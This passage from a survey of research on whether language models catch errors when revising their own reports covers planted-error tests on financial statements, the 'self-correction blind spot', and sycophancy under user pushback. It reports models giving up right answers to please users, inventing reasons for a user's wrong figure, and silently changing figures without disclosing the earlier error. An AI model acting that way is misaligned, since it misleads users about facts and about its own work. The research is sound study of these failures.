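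The revision method matters too. In averages that Tie and colleagues report across several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%, while a version of Reflexion lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 86.5% to 67.6%. Neither method used outside tools. The GPQA gain probably overstates what revision can do. The questions normally have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and a starting score below that suggests a problem with the first prompt or the answer format.

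### Errors planted in financial statements

Financial statements should suit this kind of checking because many of their figures have to agree. For instance, assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and the closing cash on the cash flow statement must match the cash on the balance sheet. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) tested whether models could tell consistent statements from inconsistent ones. The models had not written the statements, so the experiment measures how well they detect inconsistencies without the added difficulty of judging their own text.

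Panda took the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of 43 companies in the S&P 500 and planted errors by changing one figure at a time. Most changes were between 0.5% and 20%, up or down at random. Some broke a sum within one statement, and others broke a link between two statements or two years. The models saw a sample of 108 cases. Panda excluded three because the altered figure did not appear in the text shown to the models, which left 43 clean sets of statements and 62 with an error.

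The prompt listed relationships to check step by step but did not indicate whether a set contained an error. Panda completed 14 model runs and tested a simple program that checked 15 fixed accounting rules.

| Checker | Errors detected | Clean statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
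| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Program with 15 rules | 52% | 0% |

Seven models flagged every case, so their perfect detection rate is no evidence that they could find errors. The test also counted an error as detected whenever a model said there was one, even if its reason was wrong. A model that objected to something harmless in a company's clean statements could repeat the objection to the altered version and get credit.

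The prompt probably caused many of the false alarms. One of its listed checks was whether cash, accounts receivable and inventory add up to total current assets. Most companies have other current assets, which Panda's simplified statements left out. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 correctly added the three items to get $18.2 billion, then reported an error because the stated total was $35.0 billion. In 39 of its 41 false alarms, it found a real difference that came from omitted lines and reported it as an error.

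We don't know how much a better prompt would help. Panda wrote a version that warns about missing lines but did not test it. Panda tested only MiniMax M2.5 with other prompts, one without the list of relationships and one with worked examples, and it flagged every clean statement each time. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms with the same list that misled most of the other models, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 flagged everything. A newer version of a model is therefore not necessarily a better checker.

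Even Claude Sonnet 4's result was partly due to decimals in the altered figures. For example, changing $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures, the model's detection rate fell to 79%, still without false alarms. With only 43 clean cases, however, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 8%.

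The program's mistakes show a limit that applies to any check for internal consistency. In the full collection of 1,942 planted errors, it caught every error that broke a link between two statements, but only 31% of errors in sums and 14% of errors between years. At its strictest setting, detection depended on whether one of its 15 rules used the altered figure, and the size of the change made almost no difference. Panda also tried 30 rules, which caught every error but also flagged every clean statement.

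In prose, a model must also find the two passages that disagree. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted errors in 973 financial documents, most of them in Chinese. One kind of error required reasoning across the document, such as growth given as 10.9% in the text and 5.7% in a later table. To get credit, a model had to quote the faulty sentence and name the type of error. GPT-4o found 57% of these cross-document errors, while human reviewers found 44%. But only 28% of its reports of such errors were correct, compared with 85% for the humans. Scores also fell as documents grew longer. GPT-4o is now an old model, and it had helped to write and filter the planted errors, which may have raised its scores.

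### Why a conflated figure may leave no contradiction

Planted errors of this kind are often easier to find than the ones a model makes while writing. An experimenter changes only one number, which may then disagree with the others. In the invented company's draft, by contrast, the model calculated the other figures from the wrong one.

Suppose an experimenter took a correct report on the company and changed the 2025 revenue from $4.2bn to $5.2bn. The table compares the altered report with the model's own draft, which contains the same error.

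| Check | $5.2bn planted in a correct report | $5.2bn in the model's own draft |
|---|---|---|
| Growth from $3.5bn | Stated 20%, calculated 49% | Stated 49%, calculated 49% |
| Share of a $26bn market | Stated 16%, calculated 20% | Stated 20%, calculated 20% |

A careful reader could find the planted error from either row. In the model's draft, both calculations agree with the wrong figure, so checking them may make a reviser more confident in it. Detection rates for planted contradictions therefore probably overstate how often a model would catch a conflation it had carried through its own report.

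Some conflations can be detected from the draft itself. If the draft also listed the revenue for all four quarters, they would add up to $4.2bn, not $5.2bn. If it gave only the last quarter's $1.3bn, an alert reader might notice that $5.2bn is exactly four times as much. A list of rivals' market shares might add up to more than 100%. But a plausible figure from the wrong fiscal year or segment may appear only once, with nothing in the draft to compare it with. To find that error, the model needs the source or a reliable memory of the company.

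### The closest test so far

A direct test would give a model its own report, containing a conflated figure whose location the experimenters know, and ask it only to revise the report. No published experiment appears to have done this. In the closest one, *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026), three small open models checked their own short answers to questions about company finances.

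Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Mistral-Small-24B each wrote an answer from the evidence supplied. Each model then received its answer and the same evidence again, with instructions to revise only where necessary and to make sure that each value had the right company, period, unit and accounting concept. The instructions listed these ways of conflating figures without indicating whether the answer contained any such error. The researchers broke each correct answer into the separate facts it had to state, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged which of these the model's answer got right before and after revision.

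On average, the models repaired 8.1% of the facts they had missed or got wrong, and spoiled 6.7% of those they had got right. At these rates, revision helps only if more than about 45% of the facts were wrong or missing to begin with. In a report with 100 figures, 8 of them wrong, the same rates would repair fewer than one and spoil about six. This is a rough estimate, because many of the faults in the short answers were omissions, not wrong figures. The models' scores on the three sets of questions all changed by less than one point.

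Guo and colleagues give two examples of how such a check can fail even when the source is available. In the first, the draft gives a company's fiscal 2024 net sales as $3,987.2 million, which is the 2023 figure. The correct figure is $4,210.6 million. The check finds $3,987.2 million in the income statement and leaves the error uncorrected. In the second, the draft correctly reports that capital spending rose by 12.4%, from $1,142 million to $1,284 million. The check divides the increase by the later figure instead of the earlier one and changes the percentage to 11.1%.

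More specific guidance worked better. The researchers built a system that estimated whether an answer needed repair, chose what to check, pointed to a relevant passage or sentence, and limited how much the model could change. It repaired 14.6% of the missed facts and spoiled 2.1% of the correct ones. Without the pointers, Qwen3-14B's score on one set of questions fell from 35.6% to 28.9%, and Mistral's on another fell from 73.0% to 70.3%. This supports the view that hints help when they are accurate enough. For calculations, the pointers overlapped the right part of the answer 69% of the time, close to the accuracy Tyen and colleagues found necessary, although the two measures differ. The system had learned from thousands of answers with labelled errors, help that a model revising its own report would lack.

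The experiment tests the question only indirectly. The answers were at most a few hundred words long, and the results do not separate conflated figures from omissions and arithmetic errors. Each check began with a new prompt, whereas a user would usually ask for a revision later in the same conversation. The three models date from 2025 and are much smaller than the leading ones. Across all the experiments above, the most recent evidence is from GPT-5.5, which Panda tested in May 2026. None of the models that revised or checked text came out in the second half of that year.

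Two projects from late 2026 examined errors in AI agents' own writing. In *KAPPA* (2026), a system for checking proofs in statistics papers, the agent's reports contained errors in every run. *PaperAnchor* (2026) looked for wrong numbers in the work of agents that write research papers. In both cases a separate checker found the errors, so the results don't show how many the agents would have found if told only to revise.

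## How a model treats an error in its own text and the same error in someone else's

When a user asks a chatbot to revise its report, the draft appears in the conversation as the model's own words. Researchers have shown models the same wrong statement, sometimes as their own work and sometimes as someone else's. Many models corrected it far more often when it seemed to come from someone else. But most of these tests used errors that researchers had inserted, and small models rarely corrected errors they had made themselves, even when a user seemed to have written them.

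### Moving an error from one turn to another

Chat software stores a conversation as one long text divided into turns, and a marker at the start of each turn gives its role. "User" marks what the person typed, "assistant" what the model wrote, "tool" the output of a program such as a calculator, and "system" the developer's instructions. The model receives the whole text and continues it. The markers are its only record of who wrote what, so an experimenter can put a sentence into the assistant's turn and the model will continue as if it had written that sentence.

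Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used this to place the same error in either turn. In the simplest example, the question was 1 + 1 and the wrong answer was 3. When both were in the user's turn, the model replied that the answer was 2. When the wrong answer was in the assistant's turn, the model stopped there and left it uncorrected. Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot, and measures it as

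1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases when the error is in the user's turn, but in only 20 of 100 when the error is in its own. Its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. A model that does equally well in both places scores zero, and one that does better with its own errors scores below zero. Because the measure is a ratio, it does not show how many errors a model corrects. A model that was right in only 8 of 100 cases with the user's errors and 2 of 100 with its own would also score 75%.

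The comparison separates a lack of knowledge from other reasons for leaving an error in place. If a model corrects an error in the user's turn but leaves the same error in its own, it has the knowledge to correct the error and must have left it for another reason.

### Results for planted errors

Tsui used three sets of problems:

- 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, each with a wrong answer
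- 1,313 GSM8K problems, with a mistake that GPT-4.1 had planted in the worked solution
- 448 harder maths problems, with mistakes that a language model had made while solving them

The mistakes in the hardest set were real, but they came from a different model than the ones tested. The table gives the average accuracy of 14 open models, none using extended reasoning.

| Position of the error | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
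|---|---|---|---|
| User's turn | 91% | 88% | 62% |
| Model's turn | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| Model's turn, followed by "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%, but the models differed widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 98% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of two commercial models that Tsui also tested, had an average blind spot of 41.4%. Difficulty can't explain its blind spot, which was largest on the trivial questions. There it corrected nearly every error in the user's turn but only 43% of those in its own.

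These figures do not estimate how many errors a model would miss when revising a report, because in the model's-turn test nobody asks for a check and the model continues from the wrong statement. In the user's-turn test, the model starts a new turn, as it would after a revision request. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the role from the effect of starting a new turn.

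### "Wait" and training on corrections

Adding "Wait" after the error in the model's turn reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could evidently correct most of these errors when the error was followed by a word that often precedes a correction.

But every problem in the benchmark contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model change a correct statement. The method also requires access to the assistant's turn, which most commercial models don't allow.

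Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Models learn to chat from example conversations, and the people who write or choose these examples prefer polished answers to ones that make a mistake and then correct it. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "Hold on", in several datasets. In five datasets used to train ordinary chat models, the typical example contained none. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected their own errors more often than the same errors in someone else's text.

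To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning datasets, and its average blind spot fell by 76.0%. On the school maths problems, it corrected 36.3% of errors in its own turn, up from 1.9%. Its accuracy with errors in the user's turn fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. This fall slightly exaggerates the reduction in the blind spot, but it also suggests that the model had not simply become better at maths. Over 98% of the training examples were about other subjects, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself.

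### Errors the models had really made

The most important result for reports comes from a smaller test. Tsui collected natural errors from three small models, put each error in the user's turn, and asked the model that had made it to respond. The table shows how often the model then reached the right answer, with the number of errors in brackets.

| Model | Maths, ProcessBench | Maths, RewardBench 2 | Factual questions, RewardBench 2 |
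|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 6.1% (198) | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.4% (172) | not tested | 5.3% (76) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.9% (274) | 4.3% (138) | 10.8% (130) |

Some ProcessBench problems are at olympiad level, but excluding the hardest groups raised self-correction rates only to between 10.5% and 12.5%. Qwen2-7B corrected 10.5% of its own errors on the easier problems. In the main benchmark, it corrected 66% of another model's errors on the harder maths set when they appeared in the user's turn. The gap is large, although the comparison is rough because the problems differ.

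The likely reason is how researchers select the two kinds of error. They usually plant errors in problems that the model can solve, so the planted statement conflicts with what the model would have written. A natural error is one the model did write, and the misunderstanding or missing knowledge behind it remains when the statement is moved to another turn. Suppose a model reported the invented company's 2025 revenue as $5.2bn because it mistook an annualised quarterly figure for the full-year total. It will probably accept the same sentence from a user. If it knew the difference but copied from the wrong line, it has a better chance of noticing the error. Stronger models may make fewer slips of that kind. In Li's experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo attributed 62% of its errors to calculation, and DeepSeek-Chat attributed 22%.

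The blind-spot formula does not work for natural errors, because the models had left all of them uncorrected. Accuracy in their own turn is therefore zero by definition, and any model that corrects even one error in the user's turn scores 100%. Tsui instead treats the range of 4.3% to 10.8% as a minimum for the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to correct. At those rates, a model would correct fewer than one in eight wrong figures in a draft, even if the draft seemed to be someone else's. Larger models might do better, and Tsui did not run this test on reasoning models. The result is still relevant to review in a fresh session. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes such review as a way to avoid the blind spot but does not test whether it has that effect.

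In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference when they tried to train models to correct themselves. They taught three very small models multiplication and simple sudoku. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They then tested the models on new planted errors and on natural ones, which they took from copies of the same models trained only on correct solutions. On sudoku, Qwen2.5 flagged 94% of the planted errors but 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 flagged 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones.

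The planted errors were realistic. In multiplication, the program that planted them could exactly reproduce at least 95% of a sample of natural errors. But it placed them at random, whereas natural errors occur where a model tends to go wrong. Qwen2.5 flagged 78% of the natural errors in multiplication but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the original mistake. A model revising a report could likewise say that the revenue looks wrong and then write $5.2bn again.

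### Presenting a wrong claim under another label

Tsui's models received no request to check their work. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, added one, which brings their experiment closer to revision. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning on a maths or logic problem, and kept only the problems on which the model then carried on without correcting it. Next they asked the model to audit its reasoning, name any wrong result and correct it. They compared five conditions:

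- The claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning.
- A user message repeated the claim.
- A user message repeated the claim after the word "Wait".
- A calculator's output repeated the claim.
- A system message repeated the claim in a block labelled "memory".

The claim was character-for-character identical in every condition. The researchers tested nine models in 12 settings, each pairing a model with a type of problem, and used 30 cases per setting. A language model judged whether each reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table gives results for eight of the 12 settings, calculated from the reported baselines and gains.

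| Model and problem type | Own reasoning only | Repeated by user | Repeated in "memory" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 77% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0% | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, maths | 67% | 73% | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, maths | 53% | 50% | 83% |
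| gpt-oss-20B with reasoning, maths | 77% | 93% | 93% |

Repeating the claim under another label made models explicitly correct it significantly more often in 10 of the 12 settings, by 23 to 93 percentage points under the best label. The gains in nine settings remained significant after a stricter adjustment for the number of comparisons. Reasoning models tended to gain less because they already named more of the errors. The 17-point gain for gpt-oss-20B was not significant, and DeepSeek-R1, in a smaller test, named the error every time in all five conditions. Qwen3-30B still gained 30 points, so reasoning training does not always remove the effect.

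Adding "Wait" to a user message did not help, and models usually did as well or better when the message contained only the claim. "Wait" had a large effect in Tsui's benchmark because it was placed in the model's own turn, where the model had to continue from it.

To test whether the gains came from repetition drawing the model's attention to the claim, the researchers put the second copy in Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning. The rate rose only from 17% to 23%, compared with 70% when the copy was in the memory block. Much of the gain came from the word "memory", not only from the message's role. When the researchers replaced that word with a nonsense word in the same system message, the rate was 30%, no better than the 33% they got by putting plain brackets around the claim.

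General warnings rarely led Qwen2.5-72B to name the wrong claim. It did so in 3% of cases when the researchers told it that its previous thoughts might contain errors, and in none when they told it that its arithmetic might be wrong. Part of the drop may have occurred because these warnings replaced the audit request, which had explicitly asked for errors.

In ordinary revision, nobody has identified the wrong claim in advance. If a separate tool flagged suspicious figures, some of them would be correct, and the experiment did not test how often a model would reject a correct claim attributed to a different source. Models also tend to agree with users, so presenting a wrong figure as the user's own could make a model less likely to reject it.

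### Right answers without a correction

Chen and colleagues scored only whether the model named the error. When the wrong claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B named it in 17% of cases but gave the correct final answer in 77%. Llama-3.3-70B never named it but answered correctly in 70%. The models often recalculated the result without mentioning the mistake. Changing the label had no significant effect on final answers. For Llama, the memory block raised the naming rate to 87%, while correct final answers fell from 70% to 57%, though that drop could be due to chance.

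Silently recalculating a figure is usually good enough for a maths problem, but not for a report. A model might work out the company's market share from the correct revenue of $4.2bn but leave the wrong figure of $5.2bn two paragraphs earlier, so the report contradicts itself. If the model rewrites the whole report, it might remove the wrong figure without comment, and the user would not learn that an earlier version, which may already be in circulation, was wrong.

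Self-Refine, a 2023 method of repeated feedback and rewriting, helped GPT-4o but not the open models. On the same kind of maths problems, GPT-4o named the error in 63% of cases with Self-Refine, compared with 32% with a plain audit request. Qwen2.5-72B named it in 7% of cases with Self-Refine and Llama-3.3-70B in none, both lower than with the plain request.

### Explanations for the gap

Tsui's training-data explanation accounts for the difference between ordinary chat models and reasoning models, and for the effect of a few thousand examples of correction. It accounts less well for natural errors, because a model in the habit of writing "Wait" may recheck a figure and still not know that it is an annualised rate.

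The difference may also come from how models represent roles internally. As a model processes text, it turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the last word of an error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's, and averaged the difference across errors to estimate how the activations shift when the role changes. Tsui then subtracted that shift while the model processed an error in its own turn, which made the activations more like those for a user's error.

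On the school maths problems, this shift raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size had almost no effect. The direction was calculated from one set of problems but also worked on others. The representation of role therefore causes part of the gap, at least in the two small models that Tsui examined. It does not cause all of it, since Llama corrected 65.2% of these errors when they were actually in the user's turn. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

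*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) also found a direction for the user's role, mainly in Qwen 3.5 9B, but did not study error correction. Chen and colleagues found no signal in Qwen2.5-72B's final layer that predicted whether the model would name an error. They suggest that models have learned to respond to claims from others but not to treat passages in their own reasoning as something they can reject. This explanation fits the silent recalculations, but they have not identified the mechanism. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports a related leniency when models judge actions they have just taken.

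Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation of the blind spot. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and examine whether it fades as the model writes. For each step, a matrix describes how a small change in the state affects the next state. The product of these matrices describes the effect over the whole text. Its spectral radius ρ (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) determines whether disturbances die out when the product is applied repeatedly. Their theorem states that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. They estimate ρ at 1.31 for Llama-3-8B, with a blind spot of 64%, and at 0.74 for the reasoning model QwQ-32B, with a blind spot of 7%.

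The theory is meant to explain the results of Tsui's benchmark, but its proof treats a model's own error as a disturbance inside the network and a user's error as text in the prompt. In the benchmark, the experimenter inserted both errors as text, so the proof does not explain why moving the same words to another turn changes the result. The estimates don't settle whether the theory is right either, because the models with high values were ordinary chat models and those with low values had been trained with reinforcement learning, which could itself explain the difference.

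The account of "Wait" also implies that any word would trigger correction in Llama-3-8B. Under the theory, a word triggers correction if its effect on the model's state, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which is about −0.13 for this model. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous when ρ is 1 or more, but their theorem predicts a blind spot only in those models. They match the result for "Wait" by using a ρ of 0.95, at which the theorem predicts no blind spot.

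### Training models to verify their own answers

Developers can also train models directly to check their own work. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training small Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning. One rewarded the models for solving maths problems, and the other rewarded them only for correctly judging whether their own solutions were right. Each batch in the second method contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model could not succeed by approving or rejecting everything.

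The researchers then had the models judge another model's solutions. The table shows how often their judgements were correct.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

For the two smaller models, training to solve problems brought little or no improvement in checking solutions. For the largest, both kinds of training helped about equally, so the difference may not hold for bigger models. Models trained to check solutions also got better at solving problems. They solved about as many as the models trained to solve them, wrote shorter solutions, and recovered more often when they had to continue from reasoning with planted mistakes.

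This training uses the model's own errors, which avoids the mismatch that Wu and colleagues found with planted ones. But it depends on an answer key that can mark every solution as right or wrong. To train a model to check reports this way, developers would need many drafts in which someone had checked every figure, and what it refers to, against its source.

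## How the wording of the request sways the revision

People seldom ask for a revision of a report they think is finished, so a model may take the request as a sign that something is wrong and edit text that has no errors. In *CLFEC* (2026), a test of error correction in Chinese professional writing, DeepSeek-V3.2 made about 1.15 edits per 100 characters to error-free text when it worked with retrieved passages. The texts with the most errors needed only 0.72.

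The wording of the request can strengthen the hint or point it in a particular direction. The table shows how two revisers might respond to four requests about the invented company's draft, which gives 2025 revenue as $5.2bn instead of $4.2bn.

| Request | Truthful reviser | Sycophantic reviser |
|---|---|---|
| "Please check this" | Compares the figures with the source and corrects the revenue, growth and market share | Has no opinion to follow, but may change something to seem useful |
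| "Are you sure?" | Checks again and keeps every figure that the source supports | Treats the question as disagreement and changes a figure, right or wrong |
| "The revenue figure is wrong" | Looks up the revenue and finds $4.2bn, but would defend the draft if the source supported it | Replaces $5.2bn with another plausible number |
| "Revenue was $6bn, wasn't it?" | Answers that it was $4.2bn, so the draft and the user are both wrong | Writes $6bn, and changes growth to 71% and market share to 23% to match |

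Both revisers change the figure after the third request, so only the new value shows which one checked it. The fourth request could do the most harm, because the sycophantic revision is less accurate than the draft and its arithmetic still works.

### Helpful and harmful changes

Many experiments report only how often a model changes its answer, which combines helpful changes (wrong to right) with harmful ones (right to wrong). Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, get 50 right, and are then asked "Are you sure?" If one model corrects 20 wrong answers and the other replaces 20 right answers with wrong ones, both have changed 20 answers, but the first now has 70 right and the second has 30.

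| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful changes (of 50 wrong answers) | 35 | 5 |
| Harmful changes (of 50 right answers) | 5 | 35 |

Models A and B each changed 40 answers, but A now has 80 right and B has 20. A model can also replace one wrong answer with another, which raises its rate of change but not its accuracy.

In the FlipFlop experiment, which made this kind of test well known, Philippe Laban and colleagues (2023) challenged ten models on seven classification tasks. A bare "are you sure?" made the models change 46% of their answers on average, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), and accuracy fell. *SycEval*, by Fanous, Goldberg, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), later counted changes to correct answers and changes to wrong answers separately. ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave way to the user in 58% of cases on maths and medical questions, but about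 three quarters of those changes led to correct answers.

### Disagreeing and supplying an answer

A user who writes "that's wrong, it was $6bn" both disagrees and supplies an answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested these separately. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then continued each conversation in several ways.

| User's follow-up | Helpful changes (of 81) | Harmful changes (of 119) | Right afterwards (of 200) |
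|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 | 114 |
| Says the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 | 60 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 | 166 |
| Says the answer is wrong and states the correct one | 65 | 15 | 169 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 43 |
| Says the answer is wrong and states another wrong one | 0 | 30 | 89 |

When the user only disagreed, the model abandoned 71 right answers and corrected only 12 wrong ones. When the user supplied an answer, the model usually adopted it, and adding explicit disagreement made little difference. Most of the 15 harmful changes in the fourth row are scoring errors, because the model's first answer was another acceptable form of the correct one. Other small models behaved similarly. In every full-sized test that Tran kept, stating the correct answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing with the model.

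Some errors were hard to correct without supplying the answer. Qwen gave 81 answers that were still wrong after the question was repeated once. Repeating it up to the fifth turn corrected two of these, and starting a new chat corrected none. Across four models, a retrieved sentence that contained the correct answer corrected 67% to 76% of such errors, while the best sentence without it corrected 2% to 12%.

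Telling a model "the revenue figure is wrong" should work better when the company's accounts are still in the conversation than a similar prompt does with trivia questions, because the model can look up the figure. If the accounts are not in the conversation, a user who has them would do better to paste in the line with the annual revenue.

A user's tone matters too. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and challenged one model with the other's answer. The challenged model had been right in about half of the cases, and the other model was right in the rest. The table gives averages for eight models.

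| How the model met the other answer | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer should be C" | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| Neutral request to assess the answer, with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Neutral request to assess the answer, without reasoning | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| Both answers side by side, with no user objecting | 31.1% | 55.7% |

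After "Are you sure? I think the answer is C", Llama-3.3-70B adopted the user's answer in 93.9% of cases. It gave up 88.9% of its right answers and corrected 98.9% of its wrong ones. GPT-4.1 changed its answers much less often, giving up 10.2% of its right answers and correcting 33.1% of its wrong ones. Because this wording names an answer, the results don't show what a bare "Are you sure?" would do. Under every wording, every model gave up its first answer less often when that answer was right, so the models had some ability to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

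Whether it helps for the model to yield therefore depends on how often the user is right. At the average rates in the table, "The answer should be C" does more good than harm only if the user is right in at least 45% of the disagreements. For the neutral request without reasoning, the threshold is 34%. A user who has the accounts open will easily pass either threshold, but one who vaguely remembers a figure from a news story might not.

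Models can also invent reasons for the user's number. In an example from *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), GPT-5.1 was asked for the cost of eight apples at $2 each, and the user suggested $19. The model correctly calculated $16, then assumed that the other $3 was a charge for shopping bags and answered $19. Kim and Khashabi saw something similar in the conversations they studied, where models seldom apologised but changed or dropped their earlier reasoning to fit the user's answer. In a business report, a model might explain a user's $6bn by assuming that it includes an acquisition. This would be harder to spot than a changed figure alone, because the new text would seem to explain the difference.

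### Arguments without a user's opinion

Models also abandon right answers when nobody expresses an opinion. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write arguments for wrong options in multiple-choice questions. A model then answered the question in a new session. If it was right, the researchers showed it one of these arguments with a neutral note that the reasoning supported another choice. The test used 2,052 questions across 57 subjects, with the models' extended reasoning switched off.

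Models gave up between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their right answers, and GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4%. Longer arguments did not consistently persuade more. Two mid-range models gave way about ten percentage points more often to ten sentences than to one, but the steadier models gave way slightly less often. Kim and Khashabi had found that fuller reasoning persuaded all their models more, but they compared a complete argument with a cut-down one or none.

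*Who Flips?* counts only harmful changes, so it doesn't distinguish a model that weighs arguments badly from one that accepts any argument. It does show that removing the user's opinion from a request won't prevent all harmful changes. A plausible but mistaken explanation of why revenue should be $6bn could sway a model no matter who offers it.

### Why one score per model misleads

The same model can reliably keep its answer under one wording and readily change it under another. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested this on eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, with about 760,000 replayed conversations. Each replay contained a question, an answer and one line from the user. A matching control left out that line, so the researchers could subtract changes the model would have made anyway.

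One study used 240 moral questions to compare lines that stated the opposite opinion with lines that only politely disputed the answer. Models ranked in a similar order under different opinion lines (average correlation 0.82) and under different polite disputes (0.88), but there was almost no correlation between their rankings under the two kinds of line (−0.01). The table shows how much more often four models changed their verdict than in the control, in percentage points.

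| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

A model's response to "are you sure?" does little to predict its response to "revenue was $6bn, wasn't it?" Models also changed their verdicts far more often on questions they had answered inconsistently across attempts. Opus 5 was an exception and rarely changed its verdicts on those questions.

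Six of the models also did arithmetic, where the researchers could check whether each change helped. Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated when a user objected. It showed its working in 15% of replies in the control, but in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite objections, and at least 85% of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in. When the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, and it switched to the user's side in 98% of the replies that showed no working. The two models could change their answers at similar rates, but only Sonnet's changes would tend to improve a report.

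The text around an answer can also make a model less likely to abandon it. When Sonnet 4.6's earlier turn contained a complete and correct derivation, objections raised its rate of abandoning the answer by only 4 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 32 points when the turn gave just the value and the conclusion. A derivation with one corrupted step similarly reduced abandonment of a wrong answer when the user disputed it. The evidence is limited, because the effect on correct answers was unclear on new problems and Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse effect under an opposing opinion. Still, a model may be less likely to change a revenue figure of $5.2bn when the draft's growth and market share figures agree with it than when it appears alone.

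### Tests on company filings and longer answers

Most of these experiments use short questions with one answer. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions about company filings, a task closer to writing a financial report. In one set, the models had to find the evidence with search tools and often calculate from it. After each answer, the user either rejected it, whether right or wrong, and asked for another attempt, or rejected it and proposed an incorrect answer. The table shows six models' accuracy on this set.

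| Model | No objection | Answer rejected | Answer rejected, wrong one proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 67% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65% | 63% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 44% | 36% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50% | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47% | 31% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 30% | 32% |

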